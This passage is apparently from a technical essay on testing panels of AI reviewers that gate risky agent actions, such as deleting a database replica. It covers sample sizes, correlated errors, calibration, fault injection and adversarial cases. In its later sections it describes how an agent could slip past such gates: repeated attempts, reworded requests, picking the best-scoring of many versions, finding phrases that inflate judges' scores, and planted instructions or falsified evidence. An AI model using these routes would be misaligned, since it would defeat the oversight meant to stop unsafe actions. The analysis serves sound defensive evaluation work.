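A gate that meets its bound can easily fail such a test. If the target is 1 false approval in 10,000 cases and the gate's true rate is half that, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a false approval.

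With no joint failures on 130 multiple-choice questions, Chen could put the upper limit on the co-failure rate no lower than 3%. (Chen's interval is two-sided, which makes the limit about 3.7/n.)

The cases also have to be unsafe and different from one another. If one real request in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting 30,000 unsafe ones would take 30 million requests, so testers have to write most of them. The test suite that contains the replica deletion has 80 unsafe tasks, and He and Yu specify five runs of each. If the reviewers wrongly approve a task once, they will probably do so again, so the 400 runs don't count as 400 separate cases. A perfect score on the 80 tasks would rule out only wrong-approval rates above about 3.7%.

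Butler and Finelli consider a much stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They make an exception for a system that rarely receives an input in use but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days.

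A gate for database deletions is closer to this exception. At ten seconds per case, running 30,000 cases takes three and a half days. Writing the cases and working out the right answer to each would probably take far longer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and testers have no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Their formula, applied to a gate that has made no false approvals in n unsafe cases, gives a chance of about n/(n + m) that it will make none in the next m. After 30,000 cases, the chance of no false approvals in the next 1,000 is about 97%. Raising it to 99.9% would take about a million cases.

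Past success with similar systems is only limited evidence that a new gate will meet its target. If a company's ten earlier gates all met their targets, and it has no other evidence, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini think even this kind of estimate is probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in an important way.

Repairing each fault as it appears has diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyze, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs prevent fewer failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If a designer rewrites a reviewer's prompt after a false approval, the earlier test results apply only to the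 old version of the gate.

### Testing the sources separately

If sources made independent errors, designers could test each one separately and calculate the gate's error rate from the results. About 300 unsafe cases are enough to show that a source is wrong less than 1% of the time. A gate that required approval from three of five such sources would then wrongly approve about 1 in 100,000 unsafe actions.

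Butler and Finelli show how much this calculation depends on independence. In their example, three programs run once a second and decide by majority, and each fails once in a million runs. If failures are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

Measuring the dependence between the programs takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. When two of three programs fail together, the majority is wrong, so the system fails at least as often as any pair does. To show that the system's failure rate is below one in a billion, testers would therefore have to show the same for each pair. Butler and Finelli allow that someone may find a formula that doesn't need the pairs' failure rates, but they consider it very unlikely.

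Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can prove that programs fail together, but they can't prove that very reliable programs fail independently. If a gate's target failure rate is 1 in 100, one can test the gate directly and doesn't need to assume independence.

### Calibrating a panel of reviewers

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu propose a calibration procedure for panels of AI reviewers:

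1. Define which actions the panel may judge, and with which evidence, tools and model versions.
2. Collect safe and unsafe cases whose labels come from executable tests, policy engines or documented expert decisions.
3. Run candidate panels on them. For each unsafe case, count the honest reviewers that approve. For each safe case, count those that fail to give a usable approval.
4. Use upper confidence limits on these counts to set the allowances e and u, and choose the panel and threshold from them.
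5. Test that choice on new families of cases.
6. Sign a record of the results, with an expiry date.

For the fourth step, suppose the designer will tolerate more than e wrong approvals in at most 1% of unsafe cases. In a test of 500 unsafe cases, three or more reviewers wrongly approve four of the cases, and four or more wrongly approve one. The observed rate of more than two wrong approvals is 0.8%, but its upper confidence limit is about 1.8%, so e can't be 2. The upper limit for more than three is about 0.95%, so e is 3.

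He and Yu calculate these limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the 3/n rule when there are no failures. They also suggest the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases. The bootstrap is a poor choice for rare failures because it doesn't account for failures that the test happened to miss. If no observed case has more than two wrong approvals, no case in a new sample will either.

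The fifth step matters because the panel that does best out of many candidates does so partly by luck. He and Yu also warn against just splitting one family of tasks at random, since both halves would contain the same kinds of problem.

A record typically expires after 30 days, and renewing it requires new cases. The operator must revoke it sooner if a reviewer's model or software changes, if someone updates the tools or the documents that reviewers search, or if an audit finds an unsafe approval. Because a provider may change a model without announcing it, He and Yu also recommend continually running a set of known cases to detect changes in behavior.

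Under this schedule, stricter targets require many more cases and verdicts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 new unsafe cases each month and, with five reviewers, 150,000 verdicts. Ruling out 1 in 100 takes 300 cases and 1,500 verdicts. He and Yu illustrate the procedure with invented numbers and report no trial with real reviewers.

Label errors also limit the test's precision. If one in 1,000 cases labeled unsafe is really safe, a perfect gate will appear to make about 30 false approvals in 30,000 such cases.

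### Injecting faults and tracing evidence

Some failures are rare only because their cause is rare. Fault injection creates the cause deliberately, so testers don't have to wait for it to occur. He and Yu do this when they falsify the metric in the replica task.

Testers then run the same requests with and without the fault. In He and Yu's simulation, some panels approved nearly every unsafe action after a shared false reading but only 0.4% without it.

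Suppose a stale zero makes a gate approve 60% of unsafe deletions, and monitoring logs show that the metric is stale for one request in 2,000. The fault then makes the gate approve about 0.03% of unsafe requests. A few hundred tests can establish the 60%, whereas ruling out a rate of 0.03% directly would take 10,000 cases. But the calculation assumes that stale readings are no more common among unsafe requests than among others. They may well be more common, because an agent is more likely to propose deleting a replica when the metric shows no queries.

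Testers can check whether the five-source gate tolerates two adversaries by taking over each of the ten possible pairs of sources in turn. They make both sources approve an unsafe deletion, then refuse a safe one. If the other three sources are right, the theorem guarantees the correct decision, so a wrong decision points to a bug in the combiner or a dependency between sources that the designers missed. For example, falsifying the metric and the flow log might also change the human's verdict, which would make three sources wrong.

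Records of where evidence came from help testers trace such dependencies. He and Yu record the evidence each reviewer used, along with model versions, prompts, tool versions and the documents available to reviewers. Testers can plant a distinctive false value in one feed and check that the records list that feed for every source whose verdict changed. A signed record may still be incomplete, because the signature shows only who wrote it.

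### Why agreement can't certify itself

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that measuring how well reviewers agree can't reveal an error they all share. A company might still try to judge its reviewers this way because labeled cases are expensive.

Suppose three reviewers rate the safety of a deletion at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the true value is 8, but 4, 5 and 6 if it is 3. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two. In general, adding any amount to every reviewer's error and subtracting it from the true value leaves all the scores unchanged.

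Testers therefore need an outside standard. For the replica, they can query the database. Where no exact check exists, researchers often use a stronger model as the standard. Its mistakes then look like an error shared by every reviewer. If those mistakes have variance τ² and are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, they raise the apparent variance of the panel's average error by τ².

Afrin and Shihab show that two standards can correct for this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the reviewers' errors. Testers measure each reviewer's error against both standards and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the standards' own mistakes. The assumption is most credible when the standards are of different kinds, such as an exact check and a model. Two models from different families were a poor pair, as their scores had a rank correlation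 of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

A guaranteed limit takes a lot of data, even when one of the standards is an exact check. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on a panel's error from 80 pairs of answers to math problems, but the allowance for sampling error was so large that the result was uninformative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

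### Repeated attempts

A low error rate per request gives little protection if an agent can keep trying. If each attempt at an unsafe action independently has a 0.1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The total risk is 2% with 20 attempts and 0.3% with three. Keeping it below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 attempts would require a rate of about one in 10 million per attempt, and confirming that rate would take 30 million unsafe test cases. Limiting the number of attempts is much easier, as long as the gate counts a reworded request as another attempt at the same action.

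Real attempts are rarely independent. Resubmitting a request achieves nothing if the gate always gives the same verdict on it. But an agent that learns from each refusal may improve its chances every time, and the total risk could then be well above 63%.

### Choosing the best of many requests

An agent might also write many versions of a request and submit the one that scores highest. That version probably scores well partly because the judges overrate it. Afrin and Shihab calculate how large this effect can be when the score is the average from a panel of judges. Let v be the variance of the average's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. When the agent chooses the best of K versions, the expected overstatement is at most

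√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm.

For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K errors. Each term in that sum has an expected value of at most e^(λ²v/2), so the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

The variance v depends on how correlated the judges are. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, v is [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, as in the Kish formula. For the best of 100 versions, the limits are:

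| Judges | Error correlation | v | Limit on expected overstatement | Limit exceeded in at most 1 search in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Suppose every version of an unsafe request deserves a score 2 points below the approval threshold. With nine independent judges, the gate would wrongly approve the highest-scoring version in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches. If the judges instead have a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, the bound no longer rules out frequent approval, and using 100 judges instead of nine hardly helps.

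For a gate, the last column matters more than the average because a single large overstatement is enough to cause a false approval. That column uses √(2v log(K/δ)), where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit.

Both limits leave out errors that affect every version equally. If the judges underestimate the danger of deletions in general, the same version still scores highest, but the score that the gate compares with its threshold is too high by the full amount of the error.

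The bound is also an upper limit, so the actual overstatement can be smaller. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with up to 32 candidates, the average overstatement was at most 56% of the bound. They also had real judges choose among 32 answers that a small model wrote to each math problem. Panels of five overstated the quality of their chosen answers less than single judges did, but they chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often.

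The same bound holds when an agent revises its request after each score, as long as the earlier scores don't help it find versions with larger or more favorable errors. A capable agent may violate this condition. For example, if it discovers that the phrase "already retired" raises every judge's score, it can use that phrase in all later versions.

### When an adversary picks the case

Suppose one unsafe request in 100,000 contains wording that fools every reviewer, and the gate blocks all the others. A random sample of 30,000 unsafe requests has a 74% chance of containing no such request, so the gate would probably pass the test. Its average rate of false approvals is 1 in 100,000, but an attacker who finds the wording will succeed every time.

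Random sampling can therefore establish only an average, not the limit on every permitted request that He and Yu require.

Testers can look for weaknesses as an attacker would. He and Yu's list of test cases includes false evidence that several reviewers share, ambiguous policies, planted instructions that reach the whole panel, and traps for one model family. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the results, because these cases are not a random sample of what a future attacker will try. Even a thousand failed attacks would show only that those attacks failed, though a single success would reveal a weakness in the gate.

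He and Yu also suggest counting any honest reviewer an attacker could influence as part of k. In the replica gate, the text of a ticket might mislead both the model reviewer and the human. Those two would then be as many compromised sources as the gate can tolerate, and a single false zero from the metric would be enough to get the replica deleted.
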